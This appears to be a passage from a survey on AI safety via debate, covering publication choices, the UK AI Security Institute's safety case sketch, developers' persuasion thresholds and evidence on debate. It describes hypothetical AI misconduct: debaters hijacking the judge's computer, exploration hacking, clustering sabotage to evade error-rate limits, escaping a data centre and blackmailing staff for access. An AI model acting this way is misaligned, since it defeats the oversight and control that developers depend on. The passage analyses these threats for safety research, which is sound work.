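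These warnings don't predict what a team will release. Roush and colleagues gave one of the longest warnings but published their whole system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues saw no risk and kept their code private, though they did not cite safety as the reason. Neither Hammond and Adam-Day nor Khan and colleagues say how persuasive a debater would have to be before they would withhold it.

### Whether debate is dangerous to try

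Running a debate could be dangerous even if nobody outside the laboratory misused the debaters. A sufficiently capable debater might find that the surest way to win is to take control of whatever decides the winner. For example, it might persuade the judge to run a program that seizes the computer and records a victory.

An opponent offers some protection, because it is trying to win. But if both debaters would seize control given the chance, the judge must resist two manipulators. Each has an incentive to block the other's attempt, but not to make the judge harder to manipulate in general.

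One precaution, similar to the short statements that Irving and colleagues recommended, is to start with very short debates and lengthen them slowly until they become useful. A debater that only tries to influence the judge's next reply can plan far less than one that looks thousands of replies ahead. The approach works only if debates become useful before they become dangerous, and the safe length probably depends on the subject. A debate about how to stop other people from deploying dangerous AI might become dangerous at a shorter length than one about a theorem.

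Another precaution is to put the judge in a sealed room and fix the result when the judge leaves. Nothing the judge did outside could then change the verdict, so a debater that cared only about winning would gain nothing by sending the judge out to run the debater's program. This wouldn't stop a debater with some further aim. It also wouldn't keep dangerous knowledge from getting out, because the judge would remember the debate.

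A supporter of debate could reply that a developer who can't protect itself from an AI in a laboratory it controls has little hope against similar systems elsewhere. If so, whether debate can keep up with less careful training methods matters more than whether each debate is perfectly contained.

But this assumes that rival developers are close behind. If one developer were several months ahead, its own debates could endanger it before anyone else had a comparable system, and containment would then matter very much. The disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the leading developer will be, which is hard to know in advance.

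### The UK safety case sketch

The most detailed account of how a developer might use debate safely comes from the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
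3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In the imagined setting, an AI company keeps two copies of the model. One answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The other works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing research that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A separately trained "checker" version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

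The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do and *k* the number of decisions before the developer retrains the model. The stakes are low if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at risk. If a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and retraining happens every 100 decisions, the company can lose at most £100,000 before the next retraining.

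Dangerous knowledge fits this condition poorly, because one leaked explanation could do most of the harm and retraining the model would not undo the leak. Buhl and colleagues don't discuss this.

They treat each remaining error as though a fully hostile system had chosen it. The developer must then show that sabotaging a research project takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with. As an invented example, suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the agent makes a bad one 0.1% of the time, and sabotage takes ten. The agent averages two bad actions per run, and if they occur independently, it reaches ten in about 1 run in 22,000.

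A scheming agent wouldn't spread its errors evenly across runs. It could take ten bad actions in every fifth run and none in the rest, and still average two per run. A limit on the average error rate is therefore not enough without evidence about how errors cluster. Buhl and colleagues' argument also requires the runs to be isolated from each other, since otherwise small acts of sabotage could add up.

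The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say the lack of a reliable defence against it is a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, to beat her. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

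Buhl and colleagues note that exploring more won't necessarily lead to better results if the judge's rewards are bad. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as a tendency to believe claims that appeal to the emotions, won't. They expect getting good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the argument, and suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to be biased about.

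The argument also assumes a secure environment. The agent could sabotage its research, hide malicious code in what it sends out, or escape from the data centre. Buhl and colleagues analyse only the sabotage in detail. The copy that talks to researchers would need its own safety argument, covering threats such as persuading or blackmailing staff into giving it more access.

The sketch leaves misuse to logging and monitoring. That is reasonable for an argument about alignment, but a developer could prove all four claims and still have a model that helps a malicious employee.

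### Developers' rules on persuasion

AI companies also publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards those abilities would require. The three leading developers have treated persuasion differently. OpenAI included it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it from the tracked categories in April 2025. The company said it would instead address persuasion through other measures, including investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

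In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said that this ability was not yet well enough understood to include in its commitments.

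All three frameworks set thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, however it was trained, so they would apply to debate-trained models too. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is the most relevant to debate, since the company's own researchers train debaters. But a threshold for a finished model doesn't necessarily protect what the debaters wrote during training. A model that has learned to refuse could fall below every threshold while an archive of its earlier debates still contained the details it now withholds.

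### The defence that the risk exists without debate

Proponents can argue that debate adds little danger because developers are already building persuasive and knowledgeable models. Irving and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2018, pointing out that ordinary training also produces systems that fool their reward functions.

Later experiments support the view that models can learn to mislead a judge without debating an opponent. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit the judge. The consultants that Khan and colleagues optimised became better at defending wrong answers, although they had no opponent to practise against. Kenton and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed that learning to exploit rewards can make a model misaligned more broadly. If debate reduces that kind of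 cheating, it could prevent more harm than it causes.

Supporting the defence requires comparing two copies of one model, one trained with debate and the other in the ordinary way, to measure how often each misleads people when no opponent is present. The defence fails if people accept a larger share of the debate-trained copy's wrong answers than of the other copy's. No debate researcher has published such a comparison.

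The two copies may not be equally persuasive, because in the mathematics experiment only the debate-trained model practised being a critic, so only it was rewarded for convincing a judge that a correct solution was wrong. Debate training may replace one bad habit with another, and it isn't clear which is more useful to a propagandist.

The defence also assumes that debate replaces ordinary training. A developer might use both, first training a model on human approval and then improving it with debate. The developer would then have to show that debate doesn't make an already persuasive model more persuasive.

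Proponents of debate would have to show that debates involving dangerous knowledge reveal no more usable detail than asking the same model directly, and they haven't tried to show this.

### The defence that the same skill exposes deception

A debater that learns to find misleading arguments could help people resist them, and proponents have better evidence for this defence. As Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. The opposite happened with the consultants.

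Khan and colleagues also had encouraging results with human judges. Across 953 judgments in their main test, people were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could question the models. They also had a fair sense of when they were right. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. Judges' mistakes in debates most often came from weak arguments by the honest side, so better debaters might prevent many of them.

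The defence can work in the long run only if debaters get better at exposing lies at least as fast as they get better at telling them. Kenton and colleagues expect this because debate uses the model being trained to help the judge, so the help should improve as the model does. The evidence is less clear. Outside the tasks with a hidden article, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did not find that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the debaters' skill. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the supervisor and the supervised system. But success rates fell in every game, including debate, as the supervised system became stronger.

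Judges may also share a weakness that no opposing debater can overcome. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a more varied jury may reduce this risk.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges could trust the debaters' quotations because software checked them against the story. Without that check, the researchers write, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to rely on evidence that someone can verify, such as trusted documents, data or simulations.

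Somebody targeted by a scam or a propaganda campaign usually has no opposing debater to raise objections and no tool to check quotations. The scammer chooses when to use the persuasive model, but a protective critic would have to be present in every conversation that might need it. Proponents of such critics would therefore have to show who would run them and that ordinary people would listen to them. The oversight papers don't address this because their experiments supply both the opponent and the judge.

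The defence also doesn't protect against true statements that help someone cause harm, such as Bob's explanation of how to open the combination lock. Debate researchers haven't proposed another defence against such statements.
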